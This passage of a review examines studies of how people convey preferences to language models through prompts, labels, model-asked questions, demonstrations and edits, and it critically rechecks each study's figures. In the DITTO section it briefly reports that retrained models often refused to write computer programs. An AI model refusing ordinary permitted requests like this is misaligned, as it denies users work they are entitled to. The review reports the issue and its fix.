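*Promptimizer* tested this with 16 social media users, mostly graduate students, who each labelled 200 YouTube comments about politics or food. Twenty comments were used to set up the filter, 80 to review its decisions and 100 to test it. The prompt contained a general description, separate criteria for what to catch and what to leave, and four examples. For consistency, the model judged each comment five times, with the comments reordered each time, and the majority verdict was used.

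Participants then improved the filter in two ways. In the automatic condition, they contributed only labels. An existing program, ProTeGi, used a language model to diagnose the prompt's mistakes on labelled comments and write new versions, then kept the versions that scored best. In the guided condition, participants could pick a mistake to fix and explain it, respond to a summary of common mistakes, or edit the description. The software then proposed small changes for them to accept or reject. Both conditions started from the same filter and went through three rounds.

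The paper reports a final F1 of 0.756 for guided refinement and 0.749 for automatic refinement, with no significant difference. These figures can't be right, because the same table gives the guided condition an average precision of 0.717 and an average recall of 0.599, which limit its mean F1 to about 0.65. The F1 and accuracy columns appear to be swapped, which would make the F1 scores 0.638 and 0.630. Either way, the two conditions differ by less than 0.01.

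All 16 participants nevertheless preferred guided refinement and believed it had improved their filters more, even though they found it fairly demanding mentally. It may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a test on 100 comments could easily miss. The researchers also raise the possibility that participants were giving credit to their own work. Participants clearly valued control. One changed his mind about some of his labels along the way, which the guided condition allowed, while the automatic condition kept optimising for his old labels. Another said of the automatically written prompt that she "didn't really like this huge block of text".

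Adding written guidance to labels did not measurably improve fit over labels alone. Guided refinement did significantly improve the filters that participants started with, by about 0.05 or 0.07 in F1, depending on which column is correct. Participants in the original study gained less, although they had ten minutes left after their prompts levelled off. The model therefore can't have been the only cause of that plateau, though the newer tool also gave more consistent verdicts and had a better-organised prompt.

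*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of help with rewriting a prompt by hand. Nine people without professional moderation experience built image filters for two concepts, "healthy food" and "paid to play", meaning clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person used each system once, on a different concept, because someone who has spent 45 minutes defining a concept can't start afresh on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the images in every condition.

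In the manual condition, participants searched for difficult images and edited their own prompt, and they could consult a detailed prompt written by a language model. In the assisted condition, the system found borderline images for them. For example, it might show a batch of salads with creamy dressing. The participant labelled each image and, if the model disagreed, added a short reason such as "too much cream". The system turned these comments into several candidate definitions, tested each on all the images labelled so far, and kept the one with the highest F1. Participants could still edit the chosen definition. Afterwards they labelled 200 new images as a test.

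| Concept and method | F1 with the initial description only | F1 after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, assisted | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, assisted | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For "paid to play", both methods helped, and the assisted one helped a little more. For "healthy food", the assisted group gained 0.10 and the manual group lost 0.03, but the two groups had very different starting points. The manual group's definition of "healthy food" was already close to the model's, so there was little to improve. Because nine people were spread over two concepts, each row covers only a few participants, and one person with an unusual idea of healthy food could shift the result noticeably.

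The ratings of effort are more informative, because everyone had tried both systems. Participants reported needing less effort to get a good result with assistance (3.11 vs. 4.67) and feeling less stressed or annoyed (1.67 vs. 3.00), and both differences were statistically significant. They also reported lower mental demand (3.22 vs. 4.56) and less frustration (1.78 vs. 2.33), but in a group this small those differences could be chance. All nine preferred the assisted system.

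Their comments explain why working by hand was tiring. One participant said it was hard to think of searches that would contradict her definition, "because sometimes I don't know what is the borderline". Others worried that an edit made for one image would cause wrong decisions about the rest. The system found the hard cases and checked each rewrite against earlier labels, so people only had to answer yes or no and say why.

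Because the study combined labels, short reasons, well-chosen images and automatic rewriting, it can't show which of them helped. It also doesn't test labels against written rules, since the participants' labels and reasons became a written definition that they could read.

Still, the assisted system used labels differently from the participants who pasted examples into their prompts. It used them mostly to check the wording, keeping a new definition only if it matched more of the person's existing labels than the old one. ProTeGi and the search for better questions in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* work on the same principle. Someone like Nora could do a simple version by hand, setting aside 50 labelled comments and rerunning them whenever she changes a sentence. She would then see that adding "demean" had caught the remark about the playwright but also removed three reviews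 she wanted to publish.

This kind of checking needs enough labels to be reliable. When *Prompting in the Dark* ran DSPy, an automatic optimiser, on its participants' prompts and their few checked examples, it improved some prompts but not consistently. With so few labels, a new wording can score better by luck on one or two comments, and neither the program nor the person has enough labels to distinguish that from a real improvement.

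## Preregistered tests of letting the model ask the questions

People who built image filters in *Agile Deliberation* found the work easier when the system picked out the difficult images and they only had to respond. A language model can also write the questions itself, an approach Li and colleagues call generative active task elicitation. In 2023 they tested it in a preregistered study of 388 people, comparing it with written prompts and with labelling.

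Letting the model ask the questions was meant to combine the strengths of two older methods. A written prompt lets Nora say anything she likes, but nothing alerts her to what she has left out. Active learning shows her informative comments, but she can only mark them "publish" or "reject", and the comments have to exist already. A model that asks questions can raise cases she hasn't thought of and let her answer in her own words.

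Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. For Nora's comment page, they might look like this:

- an invented case to label: "Would you publish this comment? 'The understudy can't act, but at least he fits the costume.'"
- a yes-or-no question: "Do you want to remove comments that mock a performer's accent?"
- an open question: "When does criticism of an actor become an insult?"

Before each question, GPT-4 received the conversation so far and an instruction to ask whatever would reveal the most about points the conversation hadn't covered. Participants could answer at any length, even when a yes or no would do. GPT-4 then received the whole transcript with one test case at a time and estimated how likely the participant was to answer "yes". The researchers did not retrain the model. They had first let people chat freely with it, but it repeated itself, or followed the latest reply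 and strayed from the task.

### Weighing effort against mismatch

Li and colleagues write their goal as a quantity to minimise, averaged over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the prompt, set of labels or transcript that the user supplied, and C(s) is the time or mental effort she spent on it. f stands for her own judgements, and f̂(s) for the model's judgements once it has s. A compares the two, and the weights α and β set how much each part counts.

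The 2023 preprint calls the second term, A, "human-predictor alignment", which is confusing because the goal is to minimise it. In the paper's example, A is the average difference between the user's judgements and the model's, so it measures mismatch. In the version published in 2025, Li and colleagues call it "alignment distance" and note that lower is better. They also give an informal version of the goal, alignment minus cost, in which α and β are swapped.

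Suppose that writing a prompt takes Nora five minutes and leaves 30% of the decisions wrong, while answering questions takes eight minutes and leaves 25% wrong. If β is 1 and each minute adds 0.01 to the total, the prompt comes to 0.35 and the questions to 0.33, so answering questions is better. If each minute adds 0.02, the totals are 0.40 and 0.41, so writing the prompt is better. Two people with the same results could therefore sensibly choose different methods because they value their time differently.

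The experiments didn't calculate this total. Li and colleagues gave everyone the same five minutes, compared fit, and asked about mental demand separately.

### Three subjects and six methods

Some participants conveyed which online articles they would like to read. Others conveyed when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. Each person used one method on one subject, then judged the same held-out cases as everyone else with that subject: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. The researchers aimed for 20 to 30 people per group and ended up with these numbers:

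| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Labelling varied articles | 31 | – | – |
| Writing a prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelling cases invented by GPT-4 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Answering open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

The study compared labelling existing examples with writing a prompt in only one domain, news articles, where Li and colleagues had a collection of 160,000 to draw on. They had no ready-made collection of moral situations or email addresses. Even for articles, their significance tests compared each older method with each kind of questioning, but did not compare labelling with prompting. The study is therefore much better evidence about letting the model ask questions than about the choice between rules and examples.

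Labels and prompts at least went to the same model, unlike in the filter study. GPT-4 made the predictions for every group, with the labels included in its prompt as few-shot examples.

However, Li and colleagues tested written prompts under harder conditions than the filter study did. Their participants wrote one short paragraph without having seen any test cases or any of the model's decisions. Participants in the filter study had first judged 100 comments and could revise what they wrote.

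### How the score works

The model's score on each test case is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose GPT-4 starts with a 0.50 estimate that the person wants to read each of three articles. After some questions, it gives 0.80 to an article she wants to read, 0.30 to one she doesn't and 0.30 to another she does. Its scores are now 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, an average of 0.60. The gain is 0.10, even though the estimate for the third article got worse.

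Li and colleagues calculated this gain after every minute and took the area under the resulting curve, which rewards methods that work quickly. In this invented comparison, both methods end with the same gain:

| Minutes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| Written prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

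The last column averages the gain over the five minutes, using the midpoint between the gains at the start and end of each minute. Questions score nearly twice as high because they produced their gains sooner. If Nora plans to use her filter for a year, she'll care much more about the final gain than about the gain in the second minute.

The measured time also excluded the time participants spent waiting for GPT-4 to produce its next question. That makes sense for measuring human effort, but it understates how long the questioning took.

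A less obvious weakness is that the score rewards confidence. Suppose Nora would publish seven out of ten comments of a certain kind, and the model can't predict which seven. If it gives each comment a probability of 0.7, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it gives each one a probability of 1, it averages 0.70. A conversation could therefore raise the score by pushing GPT-4's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, without making it any better at separating the comments Nora would publish from the ones she wouldn't.

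The researchers also calculated AUROC, a measure that confidence alone can't raise. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" case. Questioning still generally did better, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, and the results varied more, so fewer differences could reach significance. Some of open questions' advantage on the main score may therefore have come from greater confidence.

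### Fit and mental demand

GPT-4 made better predictions for all three subjects when it had a person's answers to its questions than when it had no information about the person. The improvement was significant for articles and bread. For email addresses, it was significant only when GPT-4 invented cases for people to label.

The comparison with written prompts is less clear-cut. According to the 2023 preprint, questioning did better than written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-averaged score. The preprint doesn't list the ten settings, and its three kinds of question and three subjects make only nine combinations. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on every subject, although the difference for bread wasn't significant. For articles, open questions also did significantly better than both ways of labelling existing articles.

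The published version drops the counts and emphasizes open questions. In it, Li and colleagues report that open questions significantly outperformed the older methods on the article and email-address tasks and did about as well as written prompts on the bread task. Both versions use the same 388 participants, despite the change in emphasis. The data give stronger support to the claim that questions can help than to any ranking of the three kinds of question.

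No kind of questioning did significantly better than written prompts on the ethics of stealing bread. People may be able to explain their moral views about as well in a paragraph as in an interview, or groups of 30 may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Questioning generally still had the higher final score, but the difference was not always significant. Li and colleagues conclude that questioning reaches a good level quickly and then stops improving, though nobody knows which group would have been ahead after twenty minutes. This resembles the plateau in the filter study, except that here the written prompts were the slower method.

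Participants rated being questioned by the model as no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding. Labelling cases and answering yes-or-no questions seemed especially easy. Open questions, which the published version favours for fit, require more writing, so the easiest method may not be the most informative. The rating question also differed between groups: prompt writers rated how demanding it was to write their answer, while everyone else rated how demanding it was to interact with the chatbot, which could include reading and waiting.

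People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, those writing about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. The test cases had reminded them of things they hadn't mentioned, which good questions are supposed to bring up earlier.

A model's questions might also change what people want, which would make its success at predicting their opinions less impressive. To check this, Li and colleagues compared how often people who had written prompts and people who had answered questions said "yes" to each test case, and found no shift. This is reassuring, but the check compares group averages, which could stay the same if questioning made half of a group stricter and the other half more lenient. Participants could also look back at their transcripts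 while judging the test cases. The instructions told them to go with their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they did.

### When people contradict their own rules

Written prompts did worst on email addresses, where GPT-4 predicted people's judgements slightly less well with their descriptions than without them. The drop may be noise, but some participants didn't follow their own rules. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test.

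A model that follows this rule will get the second address wrong. The participant probably wrote down the endings that came to mind and didn't mean to exclude universities. Without the rule, GPT-4 would have relied on its general knowledge of email addresses and might well have been right.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They told participants that the study was about their intuitions, but asked prompt writers to be as detailed as possible and to imagine writing a regular expression that accepts only strings resembling email addresses. People who had never thought about which symbols an address may contain had to produce precise rules on the spot. Asking them for a few addresses that look right and a few that look wrong might have produced fewer false rules.

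On this subject, only the invented cases did significantly better than having no information, so the other two kinds of question beat written prompts partly because the prompts did so badly.

Li and colleagues report another apparent contradiction. A participant answered "no" when GPT-4 asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". The researchers treat the first answer as noise, but the two answers are compatible, because someone can think that a full stop isn't required and still accept an address that has one. GPT-4 correctly predicted that this person would accept the address, but when the researchers ran the saved transcripts through GPT-4o, it predicted a rejection. GPT-4o may have treated "not required" as "not allowed".

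Rules about values have a related problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people would agree that an AI system should respect autonomy, but that may give a model little guidance on what to do when autonomy conflicts with something else they value. The paper suggests testing such endorsements with forced trade-offs. Nora could agree that her page should "welcome all honest opinions" and then reject an honest opinion about an actor's weight. Asking her about that comment would reveal the conflict before her rule went into use.

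### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues also ran tests with GPT-4 playing the participants. In the article task, it was given short biographies to play, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. In the bread task, it played a follower of a moral theory, such as Kant's ethics. In the email address task, it was given a regular expression that defined the valid addresses. Each simulated person answered up to five questions, and the researchers used the number of questions as a substitute for the time a real person would have spent.

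The researchers also checked whether the methods that worked best on simulated people worked best on real ones. They generally did for articles and email addresses, but not for the question about stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that one sentence about a moral theory may not capture how people reason about stealing. Few people apply a single theory to every case, and someone who thinks theft is wrong may still make an exception for a starving child. The check compared only a handful of methods per subject, so even the two successes are weak evidence.

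The success with email addresses is also limited evidence, because the simulated user worked from a fixed regular expression and so had a complete and exact rule before the first question. The real participants often had no such rule, and some wrote one that they later broke. Such a simulation can test whether a method recovers a preference that someone already has, but not whether it helps someone who is still working out what she wants.

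Researchers have continued to use simulated people. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini choose among images according to a description of a style, because collecting human choices at that scale would have cost too much. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested a method of choosing informative questions on 200 simulated film fans and had a language model judge the resulting recommendations. The method did better than simply prompting a model to ask questions, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated fan came from different model families. Perhaps a model needs less help questioning a model from its own family because it can already predict the answers. If so, tests that use the same model in both roles could hide differences between methods that would matter with real people.

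### Choosing good questions

A model that asks questions can also waste its user's time. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an openly available model, the predictions for articles were about as good, but Mixtral tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant who said they liked post-apocalyptic fiction had to answer more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic emergency.

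*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, notes that language models struggle with crucial aspects of learning preferences. One response is to train models to ask questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a full user profile and generate questions that it answers. They remove those answers one at a time, then train a model to ask the questions that would recover them. They report that this made the model significantly better at drawing out preferences. The training assumes that the user already has a complete set of preferences, which the model only has to uncover.

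### Later studies with people

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between model-led questions and written prompts with new participants and a newer model. The closest attempt is the rerun with GPT-4o, which used the old transcripts and changed only the model that made the predictions. Open questions still significantly beat every older method for articles, but they lagged behind for email addresses. Since GPT-4 had asked all the questions, the rerun can't show whether a newer model would ask better ones.

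Much longer interviews by a model can gather useful information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and used the interviews to simulate each person's survey answers. Participants retook the surveys two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the simulations' accuracy on a general social survey as 85% of that consistency, compared with about 70% for simulations based only on demographic details. For example, if a person repeated 80% of her own answers, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 68% of her answers. This comparison doesn't test questions against written prompts, because a list of demographic details is a much weaker baseline than a paragraph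 that the person wrote about herself.

Li and colleagues also didn't include a group that answered a fixed list of questions. Their participants may have benefited because GPT-4 adapted its questions to earlier answers, or simply because they were asked questions at all. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Deng and colleagues that compared the two formats. One group took part in adaptive interviews led by an AI system, the other filled in a fixed questionnaire, and the resulting models predicted people's marketing ratings equally well. The two groups didn't supply the same amount of information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the questions. The same paper cites evidence that adaptive questions do better only when just a few can be asked. That fits the quick gains and early plateau that Li and colleagues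 saw, and it suggests that Nora might do as well with a printed list of twenty good questions.

Evidence from newer models better supports the idea that people find it easier to judge cases than to describe a preference. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt about how they like to choose. They could look at their choices while writing, and could earn more by writing a good prompt. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the prompt. Both then predicted the person's decisions in 13 new pairs.

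The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the prompt 71%. The difference was statistically significant but came to less than half a decision out of 13. Two choices were enough to match a person's whole prompt, and a rerun with GPT-5.4 gave similar results. When an AI system wrote the prompts instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so a prompt could contain the necessary information, but many people had trouble writing one that did. When people had to pick one of the two copies to decide for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

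Most of the new lottery pairs were slight variations on the old ones, which helped the model that had seen the choices. A prompt might have done better on less familiar pairs. The pairs came from the researchers and an earlier experiment, so the study supports showing people concrete cases but doesn't show whether a model is good at inventing them.

Questions may also affect how carefully people check the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to judge an assistant's recommendations for everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half received each recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and the researchers chose the best ones. The researchers also prepared the recommendations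 in advance so that two of the three each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, one scheduled the installation in two weeks when the task required it within one.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

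All three differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They had good reason to accept some of the additional recommendations, because theirs followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group got one of two options at random. But the people who had answered questions also accepted more recommendations that broke the requirements.

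People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned something it had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something else. They also pointed out the first kind of mistake less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. But afterwards they reported noticing both kinds at similar rates, so it isn't clear whether they overlooked more mistakes of the first kind or let more of them pass because the rest of the paragraph suited them.

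Zheng and colleagues controlled the recommendations, so they didn't measure whether the questions improved fit. Their results still give Nora a reason to test her filter on comments she has already labelled, even if the model seemed in conversation to understand exactly what she meant by an insult.

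## Studies of steering by demonstrations and edits

Nora's model decides which comments to publish and writes replies to the people whose comments it rejects. She cares mostly about the style of these replies, which should be brief, a little dry and never apologetic. She can show that style through demonstrations and edits without having to describe it.

### How DITTO learns from a few demonstrations

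Shaikh and colleagues named their method for learning from fewer than ten demonstrations DITTO, short for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization. Suppose Nora has written replies to four comments. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The software briefly retrains the model on her four replies, stopping before the model memorises them.
2. The retrained model writes ten new replies to each of the same four comments.
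3. The software forms pairs of a better and a worse reply. In 70% of the pairs, the better reply is Nora's and the worse one comes from the current model. In 20%, Nora's reply is paired with one from an earlier version of the model. In the remaining 10%, both replies come from the model, and the one from the later version counts as better.
4. The software adjusts the model to favour the better reply in each pair.
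5. The adjusted model writes new replies, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. A reply's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it since the end of step 1:

score = α × ln(probability now / probability after step 1)

The formula that reward models use for choices between replies then converts the two scores into a probability that Nora's reply is better, and training raises that probability. Suppose α = 1 and the model has become twice as likely to write Nora's reply and half as likely to write its own. The scores are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the probability is 0.80. Shaikh and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the model's probabilities had to shift much further to have the same effect.

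Unlike ordinary retraining, DITTO also makes the model's own habits less likely, such as opening emails with "I hope this email finds you well." The new samples in each round show which habits remain. The researchers tested this on the writing of ten authors, with GPT-4 judging which of two texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won 70% of comparisons when it sampled repeatedly, but only 57% when it took all its samples at the start.

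If Nora dashes off four careless replies, the model will learn to prefer carelessness, because the method always treats hers as better.

### Demonstrations compared with people's own prompts

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them doctoral students who were used to prompting language models. Each person chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They wrote two demonstrations for each of two of these tasks, and could start from a GPT-4 draft. They also wrote and revised their own prompts for GPT-4.

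The other two tasks served as the test. Each of five methods produced one email per task, and participants compared every pair of emails without knowing which method had produced which. That made ten comparisons per task and 320 in total. Each method took part in 128 of them, so the published win rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Model | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 88 of 128 | 68.8% |
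| Ordinary retraining on the demonstrations | Mistral 7B | 71 of 128 | 55.5% |
| Demonstrations as few-shot examples | GPT-4 | 66 of 128 | 51.6% |
| Participant's own prompt | GPT-4 | 60 of 128 | 46.9% |
| No steering | GPT-4 | 35 of 128 | 27.3% |

DITTO did significantly better than every other method. Its lead over participants' own prompts was 21.9 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 27.9. The 320 comparisons are weaker evidence than 320 independent ones would be. Each method was represented by only 32 emails, and each email appeared in four comparisons, so one unusually bad email could lose four times.

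The fairest test of demonstrations against written instructions compares the few-shot examples with the participants' own prompts, because both went to GPT-4. The examples won only six more comparisons than the prompts. The prompts won 25 more than GPT-4 without steering, although Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into prompts. Describing what they wanted therefore gave people most of the improvement that they got from putting four demonstrations in a prompt.

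DITTO's larger lead could reflect its demonstrations, its retraining or its different model. The change of model probably didn't help. In a separate test on 20 authors' existing writing, also judged by GPT-4, Mistral did slightly worse than GPT-4 when neither was steered and clearly worse when both were given few-shot examples. Retraining is the likelier cause, and the written prompts had no equivalent of it. The lead is therefore weak evidence that demonstrations are a better form of input than instructions, but it does show that a handful of demonstrations can be enough to make retraining worthwhile.

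The participants' experience probably made their prompts better than most people's. It's less clear how other people would do with demonstrations, since someone who struggles to write a good prompt may also struggle to write a good email.

Retraining with seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for ordinary retraining. The retrained models also often refused to write computer programs, which the researchers fixed by switching off the personal adjustments for unrelated requests.

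### The work of writing demonstrations

Participants changed nearly half of the text on average when they turned GPT-4's drafts into demonstrations. The average normalised edit distance was 0.43, where 0 means the draft was unchanged and 1 means none of it remained. Two participants changed the content of their emails as well as the style. One replaced a polite recommendation of the film *Inception* with a slangy account of being baffled by *Tenet*, and the other turned a general request for guidance into a specific question about which professors were taking students.

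These large edits show only that the drafts were far from what people wanted and took work to fix, though Shaikh and colleagues take them as a sign that demonstrations are an effective way to give feedback. The results don't include how long participants spent on demonstrations or prompts, or how demanding they found either, so the study can't show which took less effort.

The study does offer a rough comparison with rating. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also made 500 choices between pairs of Mistral's outputs. Training on the choices did not improve on DITTO. Even when the model had first learned from the demonstrations, so that its outputs were closer to the target, 500 choices did not match DITTO. If neither of two replies sounds like Nora, picking the better one gives little information about how she writes.

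Writing a demonstration takes much longer than making one choice, but far fewer may be needed. At ten seconds each, 500 choices take about 83 minutes. Four demonstrations would take that long only if each took more than 20 minutes. This comparison is based on one person, who had helped invent the method, so the ratio could be very different for someone else.

The gains also shrink as demonstrations are added. On the existing authors' texts, going from one demonstration to three improved DITTO's win rate by about 12%, and going to seven raised the total improvement to only about 15%. People who have already written a lot may not need to write anything new. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that learns from a person's existing documents how to rewrite AI-edited text, but its experiments cover only one user and rely on automatic scores.

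### What an edit can teach

When a language model infers a user's preference from an edit, several written descriptions may fit. If Nora changes a draft to "Your comment insults Mr Hale, so we won't publish it", she may want the reply to name the actor, to give a reason, or both. If she later adds a reason to a reply about a comment that insulted nobody in particular, it becomes more likely that she wants replies to give reasons, and the model can update its description.

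A correct description can also fail to help. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), GPT-4o correctly wrote that a person had shortened a summary significantly, but it didn't include the summary's length before or after the edit. Later summaries did not get shorter.

Retraining a model on a user's edits avoids the need for a description of the user's preference. Misra and colleagues used simulated editors to compare several ways of retraining on edits. One language model wrote summaries and emails, and another edited them to fit a hidden preference, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Some simulated editors corrected everything that didn't fit, while others corrected only a random selection each time, as a user in a hurry might. The researchers then tested each trained model on 200 new tasks with an editor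 that corrected everything that didn't fit.

The table shows how much editing the summaries still needed on average, measured as edit distance divided by draft length. This ratio can exceed 1 when the edited version is much longer than the draft.

| What the model learned from the edits | Trained on complete edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| To imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
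| To prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked fairly well when the edits were complete and barely at all when they were partial. Misra and colleagues explain this mathematically. Under their assumptions, if an editor produces the ideal text with a probability of at least γ, one round of editing removes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's output and the ideal. If γ is 0.2, as much as 80% of the gap could remain in the edited texts, and a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce that remaining gap.

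Combining the two lessons worked best for summaries but not for emails. For emails, learning only to prefer the edited text left 0.34 of editing to do, whether the training edits were complete or partial. The combined method did about as well after complete edits, but after partial edits it left 0.49, about the same as no training.

These tests used 20,000 simulated edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails, far more than one person would make. Each hidden preference began as a short written description, and giving the model that description would have required no edits. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

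### Simulated editors and real ones

Gröner and Chiou compared the two kinds of editor directly. In both experiments, GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles and an editor adapted each summary for an assigned audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The system either ignored the edits, put the five most recent ones into its prompt as examples, or kept a running list of inferred preferences.

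When GPT-4o did the editing, the summaries improved after one edit and then levelled off, whether the system kept a list of preferences or used the edits as examples. Gröner and Chiou then asked people to edit ten summaries each. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. Only the eight people whose system kept a list of preferences got drafts that were closer to their edited versions at the end than at the start. The 13 whose edits served as examples saw no significant improvement.

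Even the improvement in the group of eight is doubtful. All eight seemed to have settled on cutting sentences, with little rewording, and the researchers saw signs of fatigue. They may have made fewer changes because the drafts were better or because they were tired, and the measurements can't show which. The nine people whose system learned nothing didn't start editing less, which is some evidence against fatigue. But the group with the list waited longer between summaries, which may have tired them more.

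Participants also rated each draft's suitability before editing it. These ratings correlated only weakly with edit distance (−0.32), so it is a poor substitute for asking people what they think of a draft. A system trained to minimise editing could appear successful only because its users had given up on correcting its drafts.

The simulated editors' edited summaries for children were also longer than the people's, averaging 157 tokens (words or word fragments) compared with 88, and used a less varied vocabulary. Tests with simulated editors may therefore reward a system for learning a style that real users would edit out.

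Participants took an average of 28 minutes for ten summaries, including reading and waiting. No group wrote instructions instead of editing, and the system never received the description of the audience that participants worked from. A comparison with a group that gave the system that description would have shown whether editing was worth the effort.

### What people leave unchanged

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of how far people can restore their own style by editing a model's draft. The 81 participants chose writing tasks in which style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from the model o4-mini and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

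The researchers compared the texts using embeddings meant to capture style rather than meaning. Editing moved the drafts significantly closer to the participant's own writing, and the edited texts were closer to that writing than to other people's. But they still resembled the model's writing more than the participant's. They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like what the same participant had written alone.

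Participants nevertheless considered the edited texts as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. They may not have noticed the remaining traces of the model's style, or they may have noticed and been happy to keep them. If Nora leaves "We appreciate your understanding" in a reply, she may like the phrase or merely not mind it, but a model that imitates her edited replies will learn it either way. A reply she writes from scratch is better evidence of her style, but it takes more work.

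People may also change very little. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so the researchers dropped their preregistered measure of edit distance and recorded only whether people had changed anything. Some people may have left a paragraph unchanged because it was exactly right, and others because they didn't want to make the effort to fix it, so a system that counts every unchanged draft as a success may count some drafts that the writer wasn't satisfied with.

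Neither study compared editing with written instructions. A useful next step would be to repeat the vows study with some participants describing their style to the model before it writes the draft.

### Correct edits that teach the wrong lesson

Clinicians' edits to medical notes are a convenient source of training data, but they can rely on information the model wasn't given. The editors are experts who have to check each note before signing it, so collecting their corrections takes no extra effort. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial system that drafts notes from recorded conversations. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning one that the model's input didn't support. For example, a clinician might add a recent laboratory result or something a colleague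 had mentioned.

Such an edit can be correct and still be a bad example to learn from. Suppose Nora adds "As I explained on the phone" to a reply because she had phoned the commenter. A model trained on her version has no information about the call, so it may learn to mention phone calls that never happened.

The 45% figure is approximate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and a researcher confirmed 80% of the cases in a sample of 20. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With such a small sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about a third to just over half. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the model missed.

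Jeong and colleagues used real edits to show how common the problem was, but they used simulated edits to test the effects of training on edits. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays from public patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. The researchers trained each model on its edited drafts, either with all the edits kept or after software had reversed the ungrounded ones.

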